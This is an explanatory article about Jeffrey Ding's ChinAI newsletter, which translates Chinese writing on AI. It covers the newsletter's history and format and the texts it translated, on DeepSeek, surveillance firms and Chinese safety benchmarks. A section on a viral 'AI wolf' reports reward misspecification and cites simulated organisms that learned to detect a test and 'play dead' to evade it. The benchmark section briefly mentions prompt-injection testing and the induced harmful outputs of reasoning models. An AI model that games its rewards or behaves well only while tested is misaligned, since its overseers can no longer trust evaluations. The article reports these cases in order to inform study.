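# The ChinAI Newsletter: Jeffrey Ding's Translations of Chinese Writing on AI

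## How ChinAI began in 2018 and how an issue is made

ChinAI is a free English-language newsletter that shares translations of Chinese writing about artificial intelligence. Jeffrey Ding, now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, started it in the spring of 2018 while he was a graduate student at Oxford. By the summer of 2026 he had published more than 360 issues. In most issues, Ding picks one Chinese text, such as a magazine feature or a think-tank report, explains where it comes from, pulls out the passages that struck him and links to a fuller translation. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast interview from early 2021, the host Michael Chui remarked that few AI practitioners in the West can follow the field in Chinese, even though Chinese authors publish much of the material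 openly.

Ding told Chui how the newsletter came about. He had moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three, kept up his Chinese at a weekend school in an apartment basement, majored in the language at the University of Iowa and gone to Oxford for a master's degree in international relations. A new research group there, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted interns and listed "Chinese language expertise preferred" among the qualifications. Ding applied, got in and began a report on China's AI development. In his research he kept finding Chinese texts that hardly any Western analyst had digested. One was a 500-page book on China's AI strategy, written jointly by the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. GovAI's reading list, the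 *China AI Syllabus*, gives the book's title as *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative* (2017). Ding translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues. His colleagues liked the translations, so he kept sending them, first as a weekly email and then as a newsletter.

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report published in March 2018, set out the context and likely consequences of China's strategy to lead the world in AI. The newsletter began at about the same time. *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (ChinAI, 2026) dates the tenth issue to May 2018, so at one issue a week the first would have appeared around March. In the eleventh issue, *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding introduced himself as an Oxford graduate student and the China lead for the Governance of AI Program at the university's Future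 of Humanity Institute.

Those early issues had a looser format than later ones. The eleventh had short translations about two companies, the facial-recognition firm Megvii and the chip maker Bitmain, followed by general links and a thank-you to readers who had commented. When Ding thought a text especially important, he gave it the whole issue. A few weeks later, for example, *The Bostrom of China?* presented only an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. By 2019 Ding had settled on one main text per issue, under the heading "feature translation", and has kept to that since.

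### The language asymmetry

Ding translates because Chinese readers know far more about English-language AI work than English readers know about Chinese work, a gap he calls a language asymmetry. It came first among the lessons he drew from the newsletter's first year, in a review that the technology site TechNode also ran. He wrote that Chinese outlets translate and analyse big Western developments, such as a DeepMind or OpenAI result or an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, within a day or two. He attributed the speed to fierce competition in China's science and technology press. A version of the review went to *MIT Technology Review*, and The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) excerpted it. In that version, Ding added a second cause, that most Chinese researchers can read English anyway.

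This is one reader's observation rather than a count of translations in each direction, but cases that fit are easy to find. One of Ding's examples of Western work that reached Chinese readers quickly was a report on the malicious use of AI, published in February 2018 by fourteen institutions, including Oxford and OpenAI. That autumn the computer scientist Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited the report in a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The lecture took longer to reach English readers. ChinAI published a partial translation first. The translators then completed it for DigiChina, a translation project at the think tank New America, which published the full text in late November as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018).

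Ding drew a working principle from this asymmetry. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, the statement of purpose that still heads the podcast feed, he wrote that reporters in China and academic China specialists are useful, but that ChinAI instead "bets on the proposition" that the people who know most about many questions are Chinese people writing in Chinese. Years later he put it more bluntly in ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*: "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing".

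Ding can bet that a writer is worth reading without agreeing with them. In ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* he warned that an editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal of political and cultural thought, made some "overly crude comparisons". He ran it because influential intellectuals publish in the journal, and it helps to know how they see things.

### One issue, step by step

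Issue 184, from 2022, is a fair example of how an issue is made. Ding starts by scanning his usual sources, many of them public accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. For this issue he chose an article about what happens to programmers at China's big technology companies when they turn 35. It came from Caijing ELaw, an account affiliated with the business magazine *Caijing*, which ChinAI described as a respected outlet for critical, investigative pieces.

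A note headed "Context" follows a joke greeting. It links to the Chinese original and gives some background: a 38-year-old programmer, Yang Xi, had gone viral with a video about his negotiated resignation, and the article used his case to introduce the wider subject. The "Key Takeaways" come next and make up most of the issue. In them, Ding mixes paraphrase with translated quotation and keeps a Chinese term where the wording matters. One takeaway reports fieldwork by Xia Bingqing, a scholar at East China Normal University, who found that work at the big companies had become as repetitive as an assembly line. Ding points out that the Chinese term for such a company, 大厂, also means "big factory", and that the name comes from the same trend.

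A link to the full translation, in a shared Google Doc, follows the takeaways. The last item is "Four to Forward", a list of recommended reading, usually by other people, with each entry marked as a must-read or a should-read. In issue 184, Ding filled it with his own favourite issues of the past year, and in March 2026 he left it out, citing college basketball.

The shared documents have their own format. One from 2025 contains a translation of Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), an article from a Chinese AI news site (jiqizhixin in Chinese) on the government's ten-year plan for spreading AI through the economy. In a standing note at the top, Ding calls the translation informal and unofficial, gives all credit to the original authors and lets others share excerpts if they cite his version. The source, the date and a link to the Chinese text come next, followed by the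 complete article, which runs to eight pages.

Anyone with the link can comment on the document, so specialists also use it to check the work. The plan set a target of over 90 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2030. Matt Sheehan, who writes about Chinese AI policy, asked several contacts whether this meant the whole economy or only six priority sectors, and left the results in comments. Ding praised him for it the following week in ChinAI's *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*.

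A reader of that same issue caught a different kind of error, one in the original Chinese article. The article put Chinese AI funding for the first half of 2025 at 597 billion yuan, about $82 billion, while the data firm it cited had $1.9 billion. The reader checked the Chinese text and found that the translation was accurate.

Most people will read the email and not the document, so they see only Ding's selection. He sometimes comments where he doubts a text. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* relays a story from the think tank CAICT about a game between two chatbots, and Ding adds that they were probably playing ordinary chess, not Chinese chess as CAICT had said. (He writes "Safety/Security" in the title because the Chinese word *anquan*, 安全, covers both.) The document for that issue contained only the first half of the translation, and Ding promised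 notes on the second half for the following week.

### Around the Horn

About every seven to ten issues, Ding lets readers choose the next feature translation. He named these issues Around the Horn, after an ESPN sports talk show. *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, issue 365, lays out the rules. Ding previews ten articles from the past week or so, each with a title linked to the Chinese original, a summary of a few sentences and a note on the source. Readers vote by sending an article's number by email or posting it in the comments, and votes from paying subscribers get extra weight. In an earlier round Ding wrote that such votes "count a little more", without giving a formula. Voting is casual, and one reader of issue 365 ranked four articles and admitted to a bias toward the third because they had taken a course with the professor it featured.

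Ding is bound by the vote. In the round that produced the CAICT report, he wanted an article about people who resist AI, but readers voted overwhelmingly for what he called "the nerdy white paper". Losing articles can still be translated later. The 21st episode listed the Synced article as item nine and a piece on the troubles of AI start-ups as item three, and both became feature translations within two weeks.

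The notes on sources are the most useful part for a newcomer because they are a running guide to who publishes what on AI in China. The sources include ministry think tanks such as CAICT, business magazine offshoots such as Caijing ELaw, and technology portals such as Leiphone, which cover the industry daily and also run long reports. Others are what the Chinese call self-media, accounts that individuals or small teams run outside the traditional press, mostly on WeChat. Shuzi Lichang, in issue 365, appears to be one. Ding said he had followed it since 2021 but had not browsed it closely, and he vouched instead for the author, a former deputy editor of the commentary section at *The Beijing News*.

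ChinAI draws heavily on the trade press. Of the twenty previews in the 21st and 26th episodes, twelve came from technology and business portals, three from CAICT, and five from various other sources, including a popular-science platform and a studio that writes human-interest stories. English readers mostly get what people in and around the Chinese technology industry write for one another, with an official document every few weeks.

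### Who does the work and who pays

At first Ding did nearly all the work himself. Then in 2018 he developed severe neck pain and realised he "couldn't churn out 10,000 word translations every week anymore", he wrote in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). He turned to contributors. One of them, who asked to remain anonymous, attended the conference in Beijing and wrote up the speeches and slides for that issue. Ding added his own thoughts, which were rather more sceptical than the speeches.

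Some issues include work by other contributors. Lily Li, who had recently finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science at the University of Toronto and was moving into AI safety, translated the start-up article and wrote its takeaways. Marianne Lu, a technology and security policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, did the same for the *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial. In both cases Ding wrote the context note and lightly edited the analysis, so the contributor decided what mattered in the text. Zixian Ma helped with some tricky technical passages in an earlier issue.

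Readers who choose to pay fund the newsletter. Ding calls this a tipping model in the style of *The Guardian* or Wikipedia, in which everyone gets the same content and those who can afford a subscription keep it free for the rest and fund the contributors. When the number of paying subscribers passed 100 in 2019, he reported that a good chunk of their fees went to contributors' translations and analysis. Paying subscribers get extra weight in the vote, and in 2019 Ding also offered them a library document that sorted all the translations by category, but the issues have stayed open to everyone.

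Some of the help comes from outside this channel. In a footnote to the CAICT issue, Ding asked anyone who wanted to help translate the full report to get in touch, and he mentioned no fee. Readers also send him links and comment on the documents. He does not say whether he paid Li or Lu, so neither "volunteers" nor "staff" would be the right word for the contributors as a group.

Ding's sign-off describes the translations as "(sometimes) weekly". He has averaged about 44 issues a year since the newsletter began. Between 9 March and 26 May 2026, he published eleven issues and skipped one week.

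### Slow news

Although ChinAI appears every week, Ding has argued against chasing the week's headlines. In issue 184, written about four years after ChinAI began, he said that he harps on the need for "slow news" and for unsexy topics that "by design, don't attract the masses". He admitted he was pleased to have passed 10,000 subscribers, but he worried that a newsletter with a single voice, often a male one, can do harm if it grows too big, when the aim is a more varied set of views on Chinese AI.

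Ding's case for the unglamorous topics is partly economic. He explained it to McKinsey Global Institute using an article about a Chengdu company that was working on computer vision to spot defects on production lines, including those for knives. Leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 percent, compared with as little as 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea and Switzerland. Ding thinks AI will matter most through economic growth, and that the growth will come from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. He pointed to electricity, which brought large productivity gains only after manufacturers had spent decades rearranging factories around the electric motor. If AI follows that course, readers can learn as much about China's prospects from an article on knife inspection, which far fewer people will have read, as from one on facial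 recognition.

Letting readers choose the text could work against this if they favor the loudest title, and their record is mixed. They picked the CAICT white paper by a wide margin, but the *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial, a polemic against Silicon Valley, won by the largest margin Ding had seen in almost twenty rounds of voting.

Slow news also means going back to a subject. The tenth issue, in May 2018, was about MiningLamp, a data-analysis company that sold to police departments and was known as a Chinese counterpart to the American firm Palantir. Ding returned to the subject in March 2026 with a long Leiphone essay on the Chinese companies still trying to copy Palantir. ChinAI reported that the gap was "still very very wide" after eight years.

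## What the translations reported, 2018 to 2024

### Megvii and Bitmain in Xinjiang

The issue after the one on MiningLamp also covered police technology, this time in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities keep Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities under heavy surveillance. Ding translated short Chinese articles about two companies that wanted a role in the region's "long-term peace and stability" (长治久安), a phrase both articles used. Megvii, then valued at $1 billion, had attracted attention at a security expo in the regional capital, Urumqi, in August 2017. It had also become an official technical support unit of Xinjiang's Public Security Video Laboratory. Bitmain, which dominated the bitcoin-mining industry, had a new AI chip to compete with Google's. Its product strategy director, Tang Wewei, described Xinjiang as a geopolitical fulcrum on China's land borders.

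This is better evidence of what the companies were offering than of what the police did with it. Ding remarked that it is hard to tell what happens at such trade shows. He was firmer in spring 2019, when he reviewed the newsletter's first year and wrote that Megvii and its rival SenseTime were both involved in the effort to "securitize Xinjiang", and that expos like the one in Urumqi helped Chinese firms sell surveillance technology to Central Asia and beyond. He linked this to demand from the Chinese government, which wants AI for what it calls social governance as well as for growth and military strength, making public security a large market. Security firms were the biggest group in the consulting firm Yiou Intelligence's list of China's top 100 AI companies.

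These translations supported Western alarm about Chinese AI with Chinese sources, though much of what Ding published later eased it. He did caution that the police could not track everyone continuously in real time, because facial recognition made too many mistakes and cameras and computing power cost too much.

### Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence

The essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, appeared three issues later. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay along, and he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing in China. She said that Zhao was very influential and that she often read his work.

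Zhao separates the near-term risks of AI from the long-term ones. He has four near-term worries:

- a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem, the well-known puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several
- unemployment, where he argues that Marx failed to foresee high technology
- the alienation of people from one another
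- AI weapons

Zhao sees the long-term risk as superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in general, and regards it as a threat to human existence. He argues that it could be safe only if certain conditions held. One is boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and machines would not have to compete for resources. Another is a kind of self-destruction bomb inside the system, set to go off if it tried to modify its own programming. Zhao also wants a new kind of politics, which he calls an "all-under-heaven" (*tianxia*) system.

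Zhao developed the argument in a 2022 book, which explains why he sets the threshold at self-modification. According to Xuejian Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao thinks today's AI is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and has no self to act for. He thinks the danger begins if a machine becomes conscious of itself. It could then rewrite its programs, and even society's rules, to suit its own needs. If it also invented a universal language as expressive as human speech, it could redefine every program system in that language.

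The *tianxia* system is a world order that excludes nobody and secures peace and shared interests among many cultures. Zhao holds that only such a system can manage technological risk, because a global authority could forbid dangerous projects and keep capital and power in check. Zhao's proposal probably depends mostly on this authority, which makes it as hard to carry out as world government. A machine able to rewrite its own program might well be able to disarm the bomb too, and then the only safeguard left would be an authority that could stop people from building the machine.

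Ding published the essay to dispel a Western belief, the "fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China". The belief lasted well beyond 2018. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article from another newsletter, notes that people who don't read Chinese sometimes still assume there is no such conversation, and calls this "quite silly". Zhao does not represent all Chinese philosophers, though. Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that hardly any of their debate has reached Western-language media, but she finds that some of them are less alarmed than their Western counterparts. She attributes this partly to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas.

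### Zhou Zhihua, strong AI and privacy

Zhou Zhihua, one of China's leading AI researchers and the head of a lab at Nanjing University, went further than Zhao. In an article for the China Computer Federation, he argued that even if researchers could build strong AI (a machine at or above human level in every area), they should keep away from it. Ding cited him alongside Zhao in the first-year review as proof that Chinese thinkers were taking up the risks of human-level AI.

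A survey from 2021 gives some idea of how common Zhou's position was. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report 1,032 valid answers from people in China, a little under a third of whom worked in AI research or development. About 68 percent thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, but 77 percent thought people should develop it. Among the 63 respondents with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, both figures were slightly higher, at 72 and 79 percent. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64 percent.

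The survey team distributed the questionnaire partly through WeChat and groups of friends, so the percentages do not represent the Chinese public. They do suggest that Zhou's fear was common among educated Chinese people interested in AI, but that support for his remedy was uncommon. Most respondents also thought strong AI was at least ten years away, which may have made it easier to share his fear without supporting his remedy.

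In his other ethical lesson from the first year, Ding wrote that it was fair to say Chinese and Western notions of privacy differ, but "absolutely dehumanizing" to say that Chinese people don't care about privacy. As evidence, he cited Tencent's request that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology step in over Huawei's Honor Magic phone, which Tencent said infringed users' privacy. He also cited the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center's ratings of 1,550 websites and apps on how transparent their privacy policies were.

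Neither example shows much about ordinary users, because Tencent had commercial reasons to keep a rival's phone away from its users' data and the Nandu researchers were specialists. Ding had better evidence two years later, when ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]* cited a survey by Kostka and colleagues on facial recognition in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In that survey, 17 percent of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of Americans.

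### Tencent's scattered data and the Huxiu article

In 2018, English-language news outlets ran headlines about an AI arms race and reported that China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Ding complained that few people had looked at the companies' technical work. One exception was Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who interviewed Tencent insiders for a long essay that Ding translated.

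Li found that Tencent's algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users" because the company's customer data was scattered among departments, each of which treated its share as private property. The department in charge of WeChat's advertising algorithms, for example, was outside the WeChat team and could not see that team's data. Li also called the number of engineers who worked only on improving algorithms "pitifully few".

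Tencent's managers conceded part of this. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat* reports that executives told staff the company had to change its habit of letting units work apart to succeed in AI and cloud computing. The habit had served Tencent well before, since WeChat came out of rivalry between internal teams.

The second text, "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", came from Huxiu, a Chinese platform for technology news and commentary. It examined Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and concluded that the four giants had promoted a top-heavy industry, in which many companies sold AI applications but few made the underlying chips or deep learning frameworks, the software researchers use to build and train neural networks.

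Ding concluded from texts like these that Western observers "consistently overinflate" Chinese AI capabilities. He blamed sensational media and interest groups that exaggerate on purpose, but he gave at least as much weight to ignorance of what Chinese companies were doing technically. The two articles support that last explanation well. A company can spend heavily on AI and still be unable to combine its own data, and an outsider who looks only at the spending will overrate it. The articles are weaker evidence that observers do this "consistently", because Li wrote about one company and neither author measured American firms by the same standard. Insiders at Google or Facebook might have had similar complaints.

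Both articles describe 2018 and 2019, so they are out of date on Tencent. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of two new departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for large language models.

In the first-year review, Ding also questioned treating AI as a contest between national teams. His example was Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing, which had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns. Over 500 of them had gone on to Chinese technology companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Lenovo. Microsoft benefited too. Zhou Ming, one of the lab's first researchers, had come from a teaching post at Tsinghua University and was still at the lab twenty years later. Ding asked what it means to call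 such a lab American or Chinese.

### The 2019 conference of the Beijing Academy of AI

Ding applied the same scepticism to a government project in late 2019, drawing on the anonymous contributor's report from Beijing. The city's science commission and the Haidian district government had set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018, with backing from universities and companies. About 1,500 people came to its conference, which had sessions on ethics and governance as well as technical talks. ChinAI reported that the academy planned to pick 300 AI scholars over three years and give each about $71,000 a year. Its dean, Huang Tiejun, regretted that even the youngest scholar so far was not young enough, because Turing and Gödel had made their great contributions at 24.

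Ding wanted to know what the academy added. Huang had claimed credit for the world's largest object detection data set, a collection of labelled images for training software to locate things in them. Ding found that the paper introducing it came from Megvii and was supervised by Megvii's chief scientist, and that the academy was thanked as one of three funders. His "cynical take" was that the academy's contribution was mostly public relations. He exempted its work on ethics and safety, which he had covered in an earlier issue. Logogram later counted Huang among the Chinese scientists most vocal about safety.

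Ding thought better of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, whose director, Gao Wen, also spoke. The lab was sharing out 100 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) and hoped to have ten times as much within a year. It was also building a Chinese site for hosting code, in case the United States cut off access to GitHub. The contributor had doubts about the site, because programmers go where their collaborators already are, and a latecomer struggles however good its site is. Gao was frank about hardware, and his slides showed that Nvidia had nearly 70 percent of the world market for graphics processors.

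### Jokes about AI, and Chinese optimism

In 2022 Ding named his four favourite issues of the past year, all from 2021. Three of them are about how ordinary people in China talk about AI. The first was a response to a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work, who had never been to China, said that everyone who went came back talking about the optimism of Chinese citizens, whereas films and books had taught Americans to be fearful.

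Ding replied in ChinAI by reviewing the polls. The 2019 World Risk Poll supported Work's view, since only 9 percent of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines to do mostly harm over the next twenty years, a lower share than anywhere else. But Ding noted that the pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, about 5 percent of the population. About 20 percent of the Chinese sample had also answered "don't know", far more than in the American sample, which makes it risky to compare the two countries. In a Gallup and Northeastern University poll, 77 percent of Americans felt positive about AI's effect on their lives over the next ten years. Ding concluded that neither he nor Work knew which public was more optimistic.

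The next translation was a collection of jokes about AI's mistakes, compiled by a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers on the social network Weibo. The third character of 人工智能, the Chinese for artificial intelligence, is 智, which means wisdom. It is also the first character of 智障, intellectual disability, so jokers had coined 人工智障. Ding translated this as "artificial challenged intelligence"; he had considered "artificial unintelligence" but did not want to equate disability with stupidity. In one of the blogger's examples, a street display for shaming lawbreakers had picked out a face in an advertisement on a bus. In another, a school's facial recognition system had labelled a dog a stranger.

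The jokes show that Chinese readers could laugh at surveillance technology in public, but they do not settle the argument about optimism. Ding was right that Work had poor evidence in 2021, though the gap Work described looks real in later polls. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 percent of Americans.

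### The wolf that ran into a rock

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* presents an article by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan about a small experiment that went viral. Researchers had built a game in which an AI wolf hunts sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second without a catch. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was getting worse at hunting and had learned to end its life by running into a rock.

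A wolf that hits a rock straight away loses about 1 point and ends the game, while one that chases a sheep for 20 seconds and fails loses 2. If a 20-second chase succeeds with probability *p*, the wolf can expect 10*p* − 2 points, which is better than −1 only when *p* is above 0.1. A beginner that succeeds less than one time in ten therefore scores better by killing itself on a rock, and once it settles on that, it gets little practice at hunting.

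Ding called the wolf a misspecified system, meaning that its designers had written down a goal that differed from what they wanted. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed too little training instead, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training. The two explanations are compatible because the scoring rewards a skilled wolf for hunting, as the designers intended, but rewards a clumsy one for suicide.

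Most people who shared the story took it as a parable about work, and on Weibo they saw themselves in the wolf. One compared the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come, and the rock to *tangping* (躺平), "lying flat", slang for refusing to compete or work overtime. The story also set off a discussion of AI safety, and Ding pointed to a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that collected 28 cases of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" until it was over. When Ofria randomised the test, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some slipped through.

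People had often asked Ding whether anyone in China talks about technical AI safety, and he now had what he called an easy response: "Yes, and moreover, it's gone viral." That is a little generous, since the joke about overwork is what went viral. Ding had also first come across the Zhihu thread through an English blog post by Luke Muehlhauser. Still, the thread is good evidence that Chinese readers in 2021 were discussing how a system might behave well only while being tested.

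### Young people against algorithms

The third favourite, ChinAI's *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society*, came from Truman Story, a platform for nonfiction. It follows members of a group for "anti-technology dependence" on Douban, a site where people review books and films and join discussion groups. A' Bi, a graduate student in Changsha, started the group in May 2021 after reading a paper on how algorithms govern the work of food delivery riders. Within months it had nearly 16,000 members. At the time, Chinese internet users spent an average of 5.1 hours a day in apps.

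The members use modest methods. Xia Xi, who tests self-driving cars in Shanghai and used to analyse big data, suspects apps of listening to her. She checks each app's permissions after every phone update, and she shares a shopping account with her partner and mother-in-law so that the platform cannot identify who is buying. Chen Zi gets her news through RSS feeds, which deliver only the sources she has chosen. Stan uses only the web versions of Weibo and Douban, because they are slow enough to put him off scrolling. These methods do not always work. One member deleted her social media apps and then grew anxious about missing the news.

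Sixteen thousand people are a very small share of China's population, and joining a group takes one click. But Ding's 2019 evidence on privacy lacked regular users like these, and Xia Xi has inside knowledge of the industry.

### China's computing power, and who gets to keep a job

The last of Ding's favourites was an official document, CAICT's white paper on computing power. A technology column in The Hindu cited the main figures from his translation in October 2021. China's computing power had reached 135 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), up 55 percent from a year earlier and second to that of the United States. In "smart" computing, the kind meant for AI, CAICT put China's share at 52 percent and the United States' at 19 percent.

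Such totals depend on what is counted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also published a translation of CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), noting that CAICT had left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and had estimated general-purpose computing from servers alone, without PCs or phones. Ding had pointed out in 2019, when discussing the Peng Cheng Laboratory, that a single tightly connected supercomputer and a scattered set of linked machines can have the same headline figure but very different uses. Capacity figures also don't show whether there is enough demand. Two months before the column in The Hindu, Sloane (2021), in *Tracking AI Developments in China*, had picked out a ChinAI issue on China's new AI computing centres for its concern that they might not find enough customers.

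The Hindu's columnist advised some skepticism, then immediately cited a former Pentagon software chief who thought the United States had already lost to China. A translation could evidently feed the kind of hype Ding had complained about in his first-year review.

The figure is now far out of date. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports a new industry ministry total of 1,882 exaflops, about fourteen times CAICT's, though the two may not count the same machines. The "6,000 times" in the headline comes from comparing the ministry's total with China's entries on the Top500 list of supercomputers, which shows how much estimates depend on the counting method.

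The issue in which Ding listed these favourites was about programmers who reach 35. Colleagues joke that it is time for them to drive for Didi or deliver for Meituan. ChinAI gives three reasons behind the joke: programmers with families can't keep up the overtime, they find new technologies harder to learn, and there are few senior posts to move up to. Liu Meng lost her job in general services at a big technology company at 35, and a side business in baby products covered her children's daily expenses. According to the networking site Maimai, more than 40 percent of over-35s who leave big technology companies join smaller firms, and 38 percent start their own. The civil service also turns away applicants over 35. How programmers fare after 35 matters to anyone judging how well the big technology companies use their experienced engineers, but headlines about AI spending don't cover it.

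After ChatGPT, large language models became central to the newsletter, though it still covered some playful subjects. ChinAI's *LLM Riddles! How Many Can You Solve?*, from late 2023, describes a viral Chinese game in which players solve puzzles by writing prompts for a language model. In 2023 and 2024, Ding also began to cover the benchmarks that Chinese researchers were building to test the safety of such models.

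## What ChinAI has covered and argued in 2025 and 2026

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese research lab DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons step by step before it answers. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Investors panicked, and technology stocks such as Nvidia and Microsoft lost more than $1 trillion in value. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," Ding told Fortune (2025) about China's ability to produce such breakthroughs.

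On the day DeepSeek released R1, Ding published "DeepSeek goes left, ModelBest goes right", a translation about DeepSeek and another Chinese model developer. But he had spent years warning that Western observers overrated Chinese AI, based on articles like the one about Tencent's scattered data, and R1 showed that they could also underrate it. Ding conceded that observers could underrate what Chinese labs were able to build. He did not concede that Chinese companies, hospitals and military units would quickly put such models to use, and his main arguments since then have been about diffusion.

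In issue 298, two weeks after the release, Ding replied to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, on DeepSeek and export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei had written that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also thought that China could take a commanding lead even if its models only equalled American ones, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. Ding answered that he had been hearing since 2017 that artificial general intelligence was two years away. He compared the technology to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, "always two years away from being two years away", a line he repeated in 2026 in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

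Some Chinese writers drew much larger conclusions from R1. In the *Beijing Cultural Review* editorial, which ChinAI ran with Ding's reservations, the editors argued that DeepSeek had achieved its results with modest resources, and that technical progress therefore no longer belonged to rich monopolies. They contrasted DeepSeek's open-source models with OpenAI, which had lobbied the US government in March 2025 for what it called "democratic AI". They also wrote that DeepSeek's models had rapidly entered education, healthcare and manufacturing, a claim Chinese trade reporters soon examined more closely.

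DeepSeek released its next big model, V4, in April 2026. Its developers put it three to six months behind the best models in the world, and *DeepSeek V4*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, judged the gap to be wider. Ding covered the release in an issue titled "DeepSeek as Road Builder", with translations of two Chinese articles, "DeepSeek Overly Understated" and "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". He included a table of what various companies had done to reduce the computing power and memory used by attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others and needs more of both as texts get longer. Three weeks later Ding published an issue on DeepSeek's "Huawei-like" mission.

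Ding continued to correct inflated claims. That summer, ChinAI denied reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan, better known for food delivery, had done this first with LongCat-2.0, a trillion-parameter model trained on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

### Safety benchmarks

Between 2023 and 2026, Ding covered Chinese safety benchmarks and had to withdraw one of his own findings. A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with rules for scoring a model's answers. SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese benchmarking group, published one in September 2023, and Ding reported the first scores in issue 237. Two months later, the Shanghai AI Lab and a Fudan University group released Flames, which tests whether a model's answers fit human values. In April 2024, CAICT released a benchmark it had developed with an industry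 alliance. Its first round, which Ding covered in issue 261, was fairly broad and included headings such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity".

In the summer of 2025, Ding checked on all three again. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that the SuperCLUE group was posting updates to its other benchmarks every week but had posted nothing about its safety benchmark since launching it. The group had last added models to that benchmark in January 2024. The Flames page had not changed since December 2023.

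Only CAICT was still publishing results, which it did every quarter. At the end of 2024 it had tested seven language models and nine multimodal ones, which handle images as well as text, against attacks such as prompt injection. In that attack, someone slips instructions into the material a model reads. CAICT did not say which company's model got which score. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Ding concluded that the scope of the tests was shrinking.

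He added that he might have missed something. In March 2026, ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* withdrew the finding because he had missed CAICT's detailed July 2025 assessment of how safely models handle computer code. The assessment covered fifteen Chinese models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

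The same CAICT report had other results on reasoning models:

- CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the full-size version of R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content risk, presumably because a model that shows its working can produce forbidden material on the way to an acceptable answer.
- A Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which CAICT did not name, produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher when testers tried to induce it. That would triple the rate, but ChinAI gives no starting figure, and a rise from 1 to 3 percent would matter much less than one from 20 to 60.
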